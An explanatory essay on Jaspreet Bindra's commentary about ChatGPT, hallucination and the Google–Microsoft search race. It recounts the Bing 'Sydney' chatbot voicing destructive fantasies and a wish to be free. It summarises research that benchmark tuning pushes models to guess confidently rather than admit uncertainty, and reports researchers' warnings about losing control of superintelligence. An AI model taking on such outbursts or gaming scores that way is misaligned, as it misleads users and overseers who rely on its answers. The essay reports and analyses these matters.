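# Jaspreet Bindra's commentary on ChatGPT and the generative AI wave, 2022–2024

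## Who Jaspreet Bindra is and what he wrote about

Jaspreet Bindra is an Indian technology adviser, author and newspaper columnist. From late 2022 to the end of 2024, he used his column in Mint, an Indian business daily, along with talks and interviews, to explain ChatGPT and its rivals to people who run companies. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, answers typed questions and requests in ordinary prose. Its release brought generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, code or sound) to a public that had mostly encountered AI working unseen inside search engines and online shops.

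Bindra came to generative AI after more than twenty years in Indian business, and he wrote for managers much like the ones he had worked with. He did not build these systems and does not present himself as a laboratory researcher. He wrote about how the models work, which of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would come out ahead, what India should build for itself, and what companies and their employees should do in the meantime.

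### From Tata to Tech Whisperer

Bindra studied chemical engineering at Gujarat University from 1987 to 1992 and completed an MBA at the Indian Institute of Foreign Trade in 1994, according to SpeakerHub's *Jaspreet Bindra*. He joined the Tata Group, one of India's largest conglomerates, through its management cadre, the Tata Administrative Services, and worked on mobile networks there in the late 1990s. In 2000 he joined the founding team of Baazee.com, a small online marketplace that eBay later bought.

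Bindra then joined Microsoft around 2005 or 2006 and stayed for close to seven years, according to an undated interview he gave to Isprava, an Indian property company. He ran the internet business (MSN, Hotmail, Messenger) and later the retail business, which sold Windows, Office and the Xbox. After that he combined several older companies into a local search engine, Ask Me, which failed to get the funding it needed. Mahindra, a conglomerate with businesses from cars to hotels, then hired him as a senior vice president to work on automation and online selling, according to Inc42's *Mahindra Group Appoints Jaspreet Bindra As Senior Vice President*.

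Most of Bindra's later biographies call him Mahindra's "group chief digital officer", which slightly overstates his title. Thoughtworks' *Jaspreet Bindra*, a profile from a software consultancy he advises, gives it as senior vice president for digital transformation, "equivalent to the Chief Digital Officer", and Bindra used much the same wording to Isprava. Issuu's *Profile* (2023) dates the end of his corporate career to 2017, though SpeakerHub lists him speaking under his Mahindra title in February 2018.

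Bindra's nickname comes from his 2019 book, *The Tech Whisperer*, a guide for business leaders to the technologies and process of "digital transformation", which means rebuilding an old company around software and data. Penguin's *Jaspreet Bindra* credits the book to him alone. A Suitable Agency, which represents his forthcoming book, credits *The Tech Whisperer* jointly to him and Anuj Magazine, his later business partner, but Penguin is the better authority because it published the book. A second title, *The Immune Organisation*, on how companies might withstand shocks like COVID, is listed in Ashoka University's *Jaspreet Bindra* but not in some later biographies.

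AI was only one of his subjects in these years. Penguin described him as a leading evangelist for blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, and he gave a TEDx talk in 2018 on how it could transform India. SpeakerHub lists five articles under his name, one of which mentions artificial intelligence in its title. The others deal with blockchains, decentralised finance, quantum computing and a "revolution" that Elon Musk and Jack Dorsey had been discussing. He was already discussing AI before December 2022, however. In the Isprava interview, he put it first among the coming technologies, described the AI of the day as narrow, and said he expected artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, within the next few decades.

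Bindra took a master's degree in AI, ethics and society at Cambridge, with a dissertation on ethics and Indian philosophy. In *AI Literacy and the Future of Work in India* (Ranjan and Bindra, 2026), a podcast from the research institute Carnegie India, he said he spent two years studying the subject there. According to the Issuu profile, he had finished by June 2023, so he must have enrolled well before ChatGPT appeared.

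### What he was selling

Bindra sold advice to the kind of firm he wrote for. His company, Tech Whisperer Ltd, consults on digital transformation, AI, blockchain and the future of work. Endole's *Tech Whisperer Limited*, in a British company directory, lists a firm of that name that started on 31 August 2020 and has turnover under £1 million; it is probably his. MMA's *Jaspreet Bindra*, published by a marketing trade body whose Indian board he sits on, lists him as a senior adviser to Thoughtworks India, Mahindra Holidays and the accountancy and consulting firm PwC, and as an advisory board member of Findability Sciences, a Boston company that sells AI to businesses.

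Bindra expanded into training in September 2024, when he and Magazine launched AI&Beyond to teach "AI literacy", meaning a general ability to use AI tools at work rather than skill in any single product. The Week's *Introducing 'AI Beyond' Created to Spread AI Literacy Across Industries* (2024) is a promotional press release that describes being AI literate as "no longer optional - it is essential". AI&Beyond followed with a course for business leaders with Ashoka University, which scheduled the first cohort for November 2024. The accompanying book, *Winning with AI*, appeared in 2025. Bindra said in 2026 that the Indian government had also asked AI&Beyond for a free national course, and that close to half a million people had registered.

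Bindra's columns overlapped with his business, as his interview on *The GenAIrous Podcast* in about mid-2024 shows. The podcast is hosted by upGrad Enterprise, which also sells generative AI training. Bindra said he had met hundreds of senior executives in the previous eighteen months, and that nearly all of them felt they had to do something about AI and wanted somebody to tell them what. He also said that surveys, including some he had worked on, found a lack of skills to be the biggest barrier to adopting AI, ahead of cost or the supply of tools. He said he was building two small companies to raise AI skills and change company culture.

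Bindra teaches AI literacy, so he will tend to find that it is lacking, and a reader has reason to discount his sense of urgency a little. That is a reason to look for outside evidence, but it doesn't refute what he said. His interests are also mixed. On that podcast he said generative AI would first hit fields including IT services, which is Thoughtworks' business, and professional services such as advisory work, which is PwC's.

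Bindra was also a former Microsoft regional director, and he commented on Microsoft's contest with Google after Microsoft had become OpenAI's main backer. According to the dates he gave Isprava, he had left Microsoft by about 2013, some ten years before that contest began. His time there may have made him fond of the company or just well informed about it, and it isn't possible to tell which from the dates.

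### The technology he had to explain

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, or LLM. This is a neural network (a very large mathematical function, loosely inspired by the brain) that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token, a short word or a fragment of a longer one, that might come next. Given "Mumbai is the capital of", a good model puts most of the probability on "Maharashtra". To write a paragraph, the software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Bindra's shorthand for this process was "autocomplete".

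The function contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, and these determine which probabilities come out. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, has 175 billion of them. They start out random, and so does the model's output. Training is the process that sets them. A computer takes a passage from an enormous collection of web pages and books, gives the model the beginning, and checks how much probability the model assigned to the token that really came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability:

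loss = −log p(actual next token | the text before it)

If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7; if one in a hundred, about 4.6. The computer then works out how each parameter contributed to the penalty and adjusts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the model predicts text well enough to write it. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the right token is already in the text.

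This procedure rewards likely text, which is not always true. A model trained this way can therefore make confident false statements, the "hallucination" Bindra warned about. Training also ends at a cutoff, after which the model gets no new information about the world unless someone connects it to a source it can search.

A model with only this first training is awkward to converse with. It may continue a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI therefore trained ChatGPT a second time. People wrote examples of good replies and ranked the model's own attempts, and OpenAI adjusted the parameters to favour the kind of answer they ranked highly. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, had a training cutoff in 2021, and could not access the web at release.

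Bindra traced the science behind ChatGPT to *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design that these models use. ChatGPT was new in that anyone could try it. Fortune (2022) reported more than a million users by 5 December, five days after the release. They used it for free to produce computer code, college essays and replies in the voice of a pirate, and OpenAI had to pause new sign-ups while it added capacity.

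### The events he was reacting to

Within weeks the question in the business press was whether this thing would kill Google. In late December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, took up the claim in Communications of the ACM's *Is ChatGPT Really a ‘Code Red’ for Google Search?*, noting that small companies such as Perplexity were already testing mixtures of search and language model. The main product launches and deals then came quickly:

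- **23 January 2023.** Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI since 2019, announced a further multi-year investment. Press reports put it at $10 billion.
- **6–7 February 2023.** Google announced a chatbot of its own, Bard. A day later Microsoft unveiled a version of its Bing search engine with an OpenAI model inside. For Stokel-Walker (2023), in *Google and Microsoft are in an AI arms race*, the winner could change how people use the internet.
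- **14 March 2023.** OpenAI released GPT-4. Two days later D'monte (2023), in *Will GPT-4 Make Machines Think Like Humans?*, told Mint's readers that it could take in images as well as text, and that only paying ChatGPT subscribers had access.
- **6 December 2023.** Google announced Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. In February 2024 it gave Bard the same name.

Indian readers often saw OpenAI and Microsoft treated as one. *India needs to encourage and regulate AI innovation* (Srinivasan and Puri, 2023), a magazine explainer from that June, attributed ChatGPT to "Microsoft/OpenAI". The two were separate companies, which matters for any forecast about who would win.

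One of Bindra's early columns, on ChatGPT and Google, circulates without a date. He must have written it after ChatGPT's release, and the debate it joined took off with the "code red" report. He most likely wrote it in the winter of 2022–23, though a more exact date would be a guess.

### The columns, talks and interviews

ad:tech's *Jaspreet Bindra*, a conference biography, describes the Mint column as long-standing and fortnightly. The dates bear this out. Bindra (2025) used the social network Bluesky to announce his columns, and those for 3 January, 31 January and 14 February 2025 fall on alternate Fridays. At that rate he would have written more than fifty between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2024. Several are open to non-subscribers only as a first paragraph. One is Bindra (2024), in *Marketers should adapt to the new customer in this age of AI*, which he wrote for ChatGPT's second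 birthday. Another is Bindra (2025), in *This year will be about Agentic AI making big waves*, in which he looked back on 2023 as ChatGPT's year and on 2024 as the year when rival models multiplied.

Bindra also wrote for the magazine Business Today, where his author page, *Jaspreet Bindra*, includes a September 2023 article proposing "JanAI", generative AI as a public service for every Indian. That idea dominated his interviews in the following months. The fullest is *In Conversation with Jaspreet Bindra* (Gaule, 2023), which prints his answers at length. *JanAI, NOT GenAI* (Pratima H, 2023) is the write-up of an interview with the IT magazine Dataquest, and JanAI is also a theme of *In conversation with Jaspreet Bindra* (2023), an episode of the newspaper Mint's technology podcast. By late 2024 he had his own podcast, which he made with AI tools.

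Two of the talks are recorded in other people's accounts. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted a short account of his appearance at Mint's Digital Innovation Summit, and *Gen AI Unleashed* (Lahiri, 2023), published on a public relations trade site, reports his keynote on AI and work.

| Date | Piece | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2023 | Summit talk, Lifeboat Foundation | Second-hand report |
| 12 September 2023 | Business Today article, Bindra | Title and summary line |
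| 16 October 2023 | Keynote on work, Lahiri | Second-hand report |
| November 2023 | Dataquest interview, Pratima H | Opening only |
| 21 November 2023 | Podcast interview, Mint | Description only |
| 7 December 2023 | Interview, Gaule | Full text |
| About mid-2024 | Podcast interview, upGrad Enterprise | Transcript |
| 6 December 2024 | Mint column on marketing, Bindra | Opening only |
| 3 January 2025 | Mint column on AI agents, Bindra | Opening only |
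| 26 May 2026 | Podcast interview, Ranjan and Bindra | Full transcript |

Bindra repeats himself, which makes the second-hand reports of his talks more credible. At the Mint summit he compared the older kind of AI to electricity, which people notice only when it fails, and a year later he made the same comparison in his own words to upGrad Enterprise. Both reported talks and his written answers to Gaule include his line that a person using AI, not the AI itself, will take your job. The reports are less reliable on details. Lahiri reports him dating large language models to 2014, three years before the transformer, and it is unclear whether the error was Bindra's or Lahiri's.

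Nearly all of this coverage is friendly, and his interviewers seldom asked what his opinions were based on. Dataquest introduced him as having a "sixth sense" because his 2019 book had urged companies to go digital before the pandemic forced them to.

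## What he said ChatGPT could do and why it made things up

Bindra described ChatGPT as a very powerful autocomplete that predicts the next word. He said its makers built it to produce plausible text, which need not be true, so it states falsehoods as fluently as facts. Bindra (2023) wrote in *With ChatGPT, The Ethical Time Bomb Is Ticking*, a February opinion article for the Indian broadcaster NDTV, that these models "are not optimised for the truth". Lahiri reports that Bindra gave the same reasoning in his keynote that October.

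He concluded that ChatGPT was not a search engine, that nobody should take its output as fact, and that it made mistakes in simple logic. Asked whether 10 kg of iron or 10 kg of cotton was heavier, it answered iron. Autocomplete explains that mistake quite well, since people write "iron is heavy" far more often than they write about equal weights of iron and cotton.

Bindra wrote in the article that the model picks each word on the basis of the earlier one, which understates what it does. A program that looked only at the previous word would become incoherent within a sentence. GPT-3 takes in about 2,000 tokens at once and can weigh all of them, which lets it stay on a subject for a page.

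His main example was a conversation between the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. The chatbot produced a speech about wanting to be free, listed destructive fantasies such as making a deadly virus, called itself Sydney and declared its love for Roose. Bindra introduced the speech as ChatGPT's own admission that it had a dark side. Later in the same article he endorsed the phrase "stochastic parrots", which the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had used for systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. This contradicts his description of the speech as an admission. If the model doesn't understand what it is saying, a passage about its "shadow self" is a likely continuation of a chat about shadow selves and isn't evidence of hidden wishes. The conversation did prove that Microsoft's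 guardrails had failed, which was enough to support his argument.

### The 100-trillion figure and other slips

In his undated early column on ChatGPT and Google, Bindra forecast that GPT-4 would have more than 100 trillion parameters, over 570 times as many as GPT-3. This was a well-documented rumour, which The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter essay *GPT-4* traces to August 2021. Andrew Feldman, who ran the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that he had gathered from OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would take several years. The newsletter's writer, who accepts part of the blame for the rumour, repeated the figure as fact the next month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied it soon afterwards at an online meetup, and the writer published a correction in April 2022.

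Despite the correction, charts showing a tiny GPT-3 beside a gigantic GPT-4 spread further than ever after ChatGPT came out. In January 2023 Altman called the number "complete bullshit", as Futurism reported. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody of the chart, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*.

Some arithmetic would also have raised doubts. At two bytes per parameter, a model that size would take up 200 terabytes. The best AI chips of the time held 80 gigabytes each, so OpenAI would have needed 2,500 of them just to hold one copy in memory.

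Many people believed the false figure, and Bindra seems to have dropped it quickly. *The Incredible Abilities Of GPT4, Evolved From ChatGPT* (Bindra, 2023), written days after GPT-4's release, doesn't repeat it and notes that OpenAI refused to say how much training data it had used. But the article wrongly describes GPT-4 as using Microsoft's Azure Translator to converse in many languages. OpenAI had used the translator to prepare test questions in those languages, which GPT-4 then answered unaided.

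The keynote's mistaken date for the first large language models, 2014, is the year generative adversarial networks were invented. In these, one neural network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Somebody may have mixed up the two histories. By mid-2024 Bindra was telling upGrad Enterprise that Google's 2017 transformer paper had "invented" generative AI, which is too late a date because generative adversarial networks came first.

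These slips don't weaken the autocomplete explanation, which doesn't depend on how many parameters GPT-4 has, but they suggest that his figures need checking before anyone reuses them.

### From a fault to a feature

In December 2023, Bindra still described hallucination as a fault. He told Gaule that generative AI tends to produce incorrect information, and that someone who understands the situation on the ground has to manage it.

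Ten weeks later he was more welcoming of hallucinations. *GenAI's hallucinations may turn out helpful if we use them well* (Bindra, 2024) opened with the German chemist Friedrich Kekulé, who pictured a snake biting its own tail and arrived at the ring structure of benzene. Dmitri Mendeleev reportedly saw the periodic table in a vision, and Stephen King said he dreamt up his novel *Misery* on a flight. Bindra summed up the column in a message to a chat group, which a healthcare blog post, *UDLCO* (2024), reproduces. He suggested that perhaps we should think of hallucinations "as a feature, and not a bug", and use them to make similar discoveries.

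Others were making the same case. O'Reilly's *AI Hallucinations* describes a programmer who asked ChatGPT to explain some code and was told about a sensible-sounding feature of the programming language that didn't exist, which the piece calls a kind of creativity. *Why AI hallucinations can be a good thing* (2024), from Harvard's English department, appeared eight days before Bindra's column and excerpted a Financial Times article that recommended the models as a "sparring partner" for creative work.

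Bindra's new position doesn't flatly contradict his old one, though his examples are a problem. He had also told Gaule that the tools were good for brainstorming, and his 2024 title keeps the condition "if we use them well".

Kekulé's daydream of a snake gave him a good guess about benzene, but it took years of laboratory work to establish which parts were right. Chemists adopted the benzene ring because it explained how many distinct compounds they could make by replacing benzene's hydrogen atoms with other atoms or groups. But the structure Bindra credits to the daydream, a ring with alternating single and double bonds, was partly wrong. If the bonds alternated, replacing the hydrogens on two neighbouring carbon atoms could give two different compounds, depending on whether the bond between those carbons was single or double. Chemists found only one. Kekulé had to revise the idea in 1872,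 and later measurements showed that all six bonds are the same length.

Mendeleev's case is similar, even if the vision happened. He had spent years on the properties of the elements, and people accepted his table when chemists discovered gallium, scandium and germanium with roughly the properties he had predicted for the gaps. King's dream is different. A novel has to be good, but it can't be false the way a chemical structure can, so nothing about *Misery* needed verifying.

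Oliver Bown, who researches creative machines at the University of New South Wales, makes the general objection in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, written in response to a similar claim by Altman. He argues that creative work needs one process to generate candidates and another to evaluate them, and that people can imagine freely without mistaking what they imagine for fact. A language model is good at generating candidates, but its user has to make the final judgement. He cites a supermarket's recipe app that suggested a refreshing drink whose ingredients would have produced chlorine gas.

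Bown also dislikes the word "hallucination" because it implies that the model otherwise perceives the world correctly. In his view, the model does the same thing whether or not it is making things up, as Bindra's autocomplete account also implies.

*The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, a column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, distinguishes invention from error more finely. It points out that a model can be wrong even at its lowest randomness setting, if training has given the wrong token the highest probability. The model then repeats the same error every time, which is not creative. The column also proposes that a system that never hallucinated could still be creative, though more predictably. How much invention is acceptable depends on the task: a lot for a poem, none for a list of capitals, and somewhere in between for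 computer code, which a programmer can run to see if it works.

Bindra's best defence is brainstorming, and Bown himself supplies most of the argument for it. People in a brainstorming session are supposed to postpone judgement and aim for quantity, since early criticism can kill a promising idea. Rejecting a bad slogan takes a few seconds, and one good slogan makes it worth rejecting forty others. A generator that is often wrong is therefore useful for brainstorming, provided that someone with taste rejects the bad ideas.

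The same holds in science when a test is available. The ACM column cites a 2021 Nature paper by Ivan Anishchenko and colleagues, who had a neural network "hallucinate" new proteins. They made 129 of them in bacteria, and 27 gave well-behaved proteins that seemed to fold as designed. That is a splendid result, and also a failure rate of nearly four in five, which the team knew only because it had made the proteins and measured them. (The network was not a language model, and its inventions were deliberate.)

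One reader of Bindra's message brought up AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go with moves that looked irrational. Unlike ChatGPT in early 2024, AlphaGo had a built-in evaluator that estimated how likely each move was to win before the program played it.

### Why a model guesses when it could say "I don't know"

Bindra's account doesn't explain why a machine built to produce plausible text so often gives a false date when it lacks the facts, since "I don't know" is also a plausible sentence.

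OpenAI addressed this in September 2025 in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which opens with a test. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The paper compares writing true statements with an easier job, sorting given statements into valid ones and errors, and proves that a model which would sort badly must also write badly. Roughly:

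share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × (share of statements it would missort)

Two correction terms, which are small in the cases that matter here, are subtracted from the right-hand side. For example, a stranger's name gives no clue to their birthday, so if the training text never mentions the date, sorting true birthday claims from false ones is guesswork, with an error rate of one half. Doubling that gives one, so nearly every date the model writes for such people will be wrong. Facts that appear only once in the text are barely safer. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, then according to the paper, a model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

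Bindra had guessed that GPT-4 hallucinated less because it had more training data. That could be part of the reason, but by this argument more text helps only with the facts it repeats, and it also adds new facts that appear only once.

The second part concerns what happens afterwards, when developers refine the model and compare it with its rivals. Most of the tests they use give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Students graded this way guess, and a model tuned to score well will guess too. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that are alike except that one admits uncertainty and the other always guesses, and the one that guesses scores higher.

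Penalising wrong answers can make "I don't know" a better choice than guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a guess with a 50 per cent chance of being right scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1 on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Without the penalty, the same guess scores 0.5 on average.

| Chance the guess is right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 |
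|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If a test doesn't penalise wrong answers, guessing a birthday at random scores better on average than not answering. If a wrong answer loses three points, a guess improves the expected score only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. The paper therefore recommends changing how the main tests are scored, and argues that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't be enough.

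This explanation improves on Bindra's because it separates errors that follow from imitating text from errors that developers encourage and could discourage. But it comes mostly from OpenAI, whose own product makes things up, and it suits the company to blame tests used across the whole field. The statistical argument holds regardless of who wrote it, but the argument about scoring depends on how hard developers tune their models to those tests. The paper argues that they do tune for them, and that this is why hallucinations persist.

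Other researchers attribute made-up answers more to human feedback. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, so training on their ratings rewards confident invention. A third explanation is mathematical. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. By that definition, "I don't know" is also a mismatch, so the proof rules out a model that knows everything but not one that declines to answer when it should.

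A model needs some measure of its own uncertainty to know when not to answer, and the evidence that models have one is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work finding that larger models are reasonably good at estimating their chances of being right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate how often they are right. The first finding covers only questions that list the possible answers, unlike most questions an office worker would ask.

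Even in 2026, a hallucination rate means little without the scoring rule behind it, since a model can lower its rate by refusing more questions. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* instead assesses how reliable a system seems to its users. This is useful, but Bindra was worried about well-written falsehoods, and such a scale will miss them when nobody thinks to check.

### What is left of the autocomplete picture

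Late-2026 language models still typically produce text one token at a time from a list of probabilities, so Bindra's first step holds as a description of the machinery. It says much less about what the machinery can do than he and many others assumed. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Any way of writing whole texts, including a way that never errs, can take the form of next-word probabilities:

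p(whole text) = p(first word) × p(second word | first) × p(third word | first two) × …

"Autocomplete" therefore names a format for output, and sets no ceiling on its quality.

Systems built on language models have turned out to be capable of very hard mathematics. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with the trial-and-error learning used in the company's Go programs, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so a proof that merely sounds right is rejected. Later systems have produced such proofs in research mathematics.

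Training has changed as well. Developers now also give models problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward the answers that come out right. For mathematics and much of programming, then, it is no longer accurate to say that nobody optimises these systems for truth. Bindra had started to shift long before this. A month after calling ChatGPT a parrot, Bindra credited GPT-4 with "reasoning capabilities", because it had scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam where its predecessor had come in the bottom tenth. (Standardised exams are also the model for the tests that Kalai and colleagues blame for rewarding guesses.)

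His second step holds up best when nothing exists to check the answer. A smooth answer about an obscure person, a small company's history or the mood of a local market is still not evidence that the answer is correct. Much of what the managers he was writing for would want to ask is of this kind.

### General intelligence, consciousness and a shared religion

Bindra told his keynote audience that generative AI is not artificial general intelligence, or AGI. This was hardly controversial in 2023. Altman had said "We don't have an actual AGI" that January while trying to calm expectations of GPT-4, as Fortune (2023) reported. Bindra had long expected AGI within a few decades, so he was describing only the products then on sale.

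Lahiri reports him saying that generative AI can make its user more intelligent but does not confer consciousness. He came closest to arguing for this in the NDTV article, where he wrote that the model has no sense of what it is doing or why. This repeats the parrot claim, which is weaker than it looks because how a system picks words doesn't settle whether it has any experience. He may well be right that ChatGPT isn't conscious, but he asserted it without adequate support.

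Bindra hoped for a good deal more from AI than "autocomplete" would suggest. In *Can generative AI create a new religion that all could embrace?*, published three days before Lahiri's report of the keynote, Bindra (2023) discussed whether AI could devise a faith that every other faith could accept, a question from his host at a school where he had been speaking. He called it a lofty goal, then asked whether AI wasn't supposed to solve the problems humans had given up on, such as global warming and hunger.

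He listed earlier attempts, including the Din-i Ilahi that the Mughal emperor Akbar proposed in 1582, the Bahá'í faith and Theosophy. He also repeated GPT-4's joke that Unitarian Universalism is the blockchain of religions, "decentralized and open-source, but not universally accepted".

His own list counts against the idea. Akbar had an empire behind him and still attracted only a handful of followers. A language model could quickly draft a hundred blended creeds, but better text doesn't solve the harder problem of getting people to believe one and give up what they already believe.

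### Catastrophic risk

Bindra was asked on Mint's podcast in November 2023 whether AI will one day kill us all, but Mint's episode summary includes only the question, not his answer. In a mid-2024 interview with upGrad Enterprise, he listed the fear of a superintelligence that nobody can control among AI's ethical problems, alongside bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and did not rank it above them.

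He was guardedly hopeful, based on the history of earlier technologies. He said AI is only the second technology, after nuclear weapons, whose creators have asked for regulation, and the creators of nuclear weapons changed their minds only after Hiroshima. Nobody discussed rules for social media for years, but the discussion about AI began at once, so he expected humanity to "muddle through" better than before. He added that he would let a teenager use ChatGPT but not Instagram.

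The history is shakier than he made it sound. AI is at least the third case of scientists warning early about their own work. Several scientists working on the atomic bomb called for international control in the Franck Report of June 1945, two months before Hiroshima. Biologists paused some of their gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s and agreed safety rules at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Asilomar supports his argument because the early warning worked, but governments ignored the Franck Report, which suggests that warning early achieves little if the people in charge don't act on it.

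Some AI researchers have since become more alarmed. In September 2026 Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent and said his company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected a fairly gradual and manageable transition, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

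These are personal judgements, and there are no past extinctions by AI to check them against. But they do show that "muddling through" depends on people being able to correct their mistakes, as they did with social media by noticing problems and passing laws afterwards. Hubinger and Christiano are worried about a mistake that leaves nobody able to do that.

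## Who would win the AI race and what India should build

In his undated early column on ChatGPT and Google, Bindra compared how the two produce an answer. Google indexes web pages in advance and responds to a query with a ranked list of links to the best matches, which the reader has to open to find the answer. ChatGPT composes the answer itself from what it learned in training.

Bindra thought the first ChatGPT could not replace search because it gave no sources and could not look up events after its 2021 cutoff. He gave the example of Queen Elizabeth's death in September 2022. He expected this to change once a model could read the live web with support from Microsoft and Bing.

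He was right, and it happened fast. A web-connected chatbot first sends the question to a search engine, then gives the model text from the best pages, which it uses to write an answer with links. That deals with the model's knowledge cutoff and the missing sources, though the model can still misread a page. Microsoft did this with Bing in February 2023. OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users browse through Bing later that year, and launched a proper search function in October 2024.

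Bindra didn't dismiss Google either. He pointed to its research laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and to LaMDA, a conversational model that Google had built but held back from general release. By contrast, Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail, predicted that chatbots could make ordinary search engines obsolete within two years (Hearing, 2023, *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines*). Google Search earned just over $198 billion in 2024, according to the asset manager Janus Henderson.

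### A cloud war more than a search war

Bindra's (2023) column *The innovator's dilemma facing Google may well have a solution* opens with Clayton Christensen's theory that good management can ruin a great company. Its managers listen to customers and invest where the profits are, so they reject the technology that later displaces the company. Google faces this problem because it earns money when people click on ads beside its links, and a chatbot that answers the question leaves them less reason to click. According to the column's subheading, however, the fight "may be a cloud war rather than for search", where "cloud" means the business of renting out computing power.

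For Microsoft, that was a good forecast. In early 2023 Google had about 93 per cent of search traffic and Bing about 3. Microsoft estimated that one extra point of market share would bring it $2 billion in revenue, but six months later even that looked hard to get, as Dotan (2023) reported in *Microsoft lags behind Google despite head start in AI search*. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud, which made it a huge customer, though one Microsoft was also subsidising. Kshirsagar writes in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, that OpenAI's operating costs reportedly passed $5 billion in 2024, most of it for the computing needed to answer users.

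### His three hopes for search

Bindra hoped the contest would bring better search, a real competitor for Google, and an interface that served users before advertisers.

Search did get better, at least for questions that take more than a line to answer. In *Who would've thought something could replace Google*, Joseph (2025) wrote in Mint that he had not googled anything for weeks and had moved to ChatGPT. Google responded with AI Overviews, written summaries that appear above the links, and a chat-like AI Mode. According to Janus Henderson, AI Mode had more than 100 million monthly users in 2025.

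Bindra (2025), in *The ethics of AI will prove more important than the technology*, called the move from links to chat "irreversible". He conceded that a search engine built on probabilities would never be as accurate as a traditional one, which he described as a "deterministic database". That comparison is lopsided because Google's index faithfully records what web pages contain, but the pages themselves may be wrong. With chat, readers no longer see where sources disagree, because the model has blended them into one answer.

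Whether Google now has a real competitor depends on what counts as a search. Janus Henderson put Google at roughly 14 billion queries a day and ChatGPT at 2.5 billion prompts. Many of those prompts are requests for a draft email or some code, which people generally wouldn't have typed into Google.

The American judge Amit Mehta had to consider the same question. In August 2024 he ruled that Google had unlawfully kept its search monopoly by paying browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks to make it their exclusive default. The Justice Department wanted him to force Google to sell its Chrome browser, but he refused in September 2025. He ended the exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but let it keep paying for default placement, for which Apple alone receives over $20 billion a year. He justified this restraint with an argument very similar to Bindra's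 hope, writing that generative AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft.

Kshirsagar thinks the judge was too hopeful. Google developed the core technology behind chatbots, and evidence at the trial showed that 95 per cent of users never change their default. Google can build its Gemini model into Chrome, Android and Gmail, and it keeps learning from every click, while its rivals get only a snapshot of its data. These are good reasons to expect Google to stay strong, but they explain less well how ChatGPT grew about sixfold, from the 200 million weekly users Kshirsagar cites to 1.2 billion in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

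Google wants an appeals court to throw out the search monopoly verdict against it, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). State enforcers want the same court to ban Google entirely from paying to be the default search engine, as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports.

Later events have supported Bindra's respect for Google's laboratories. Three years after Google's "code red" over ChatGPT, Fortune reported that OpenAI had its own eight-week code red to fend off a resurgent Google.

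His hope about advertisers has fared worst. In January 2025 he was still complaining that advertisers' wishes shaped many of Google's links. Thirteen months later OpenAI was putting ads in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic mocked it in Super Bowl commercials (Fortune, 2026). By October 2026 more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which covered 89 countries. Advertisers in India had been able to buy ads directly since the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

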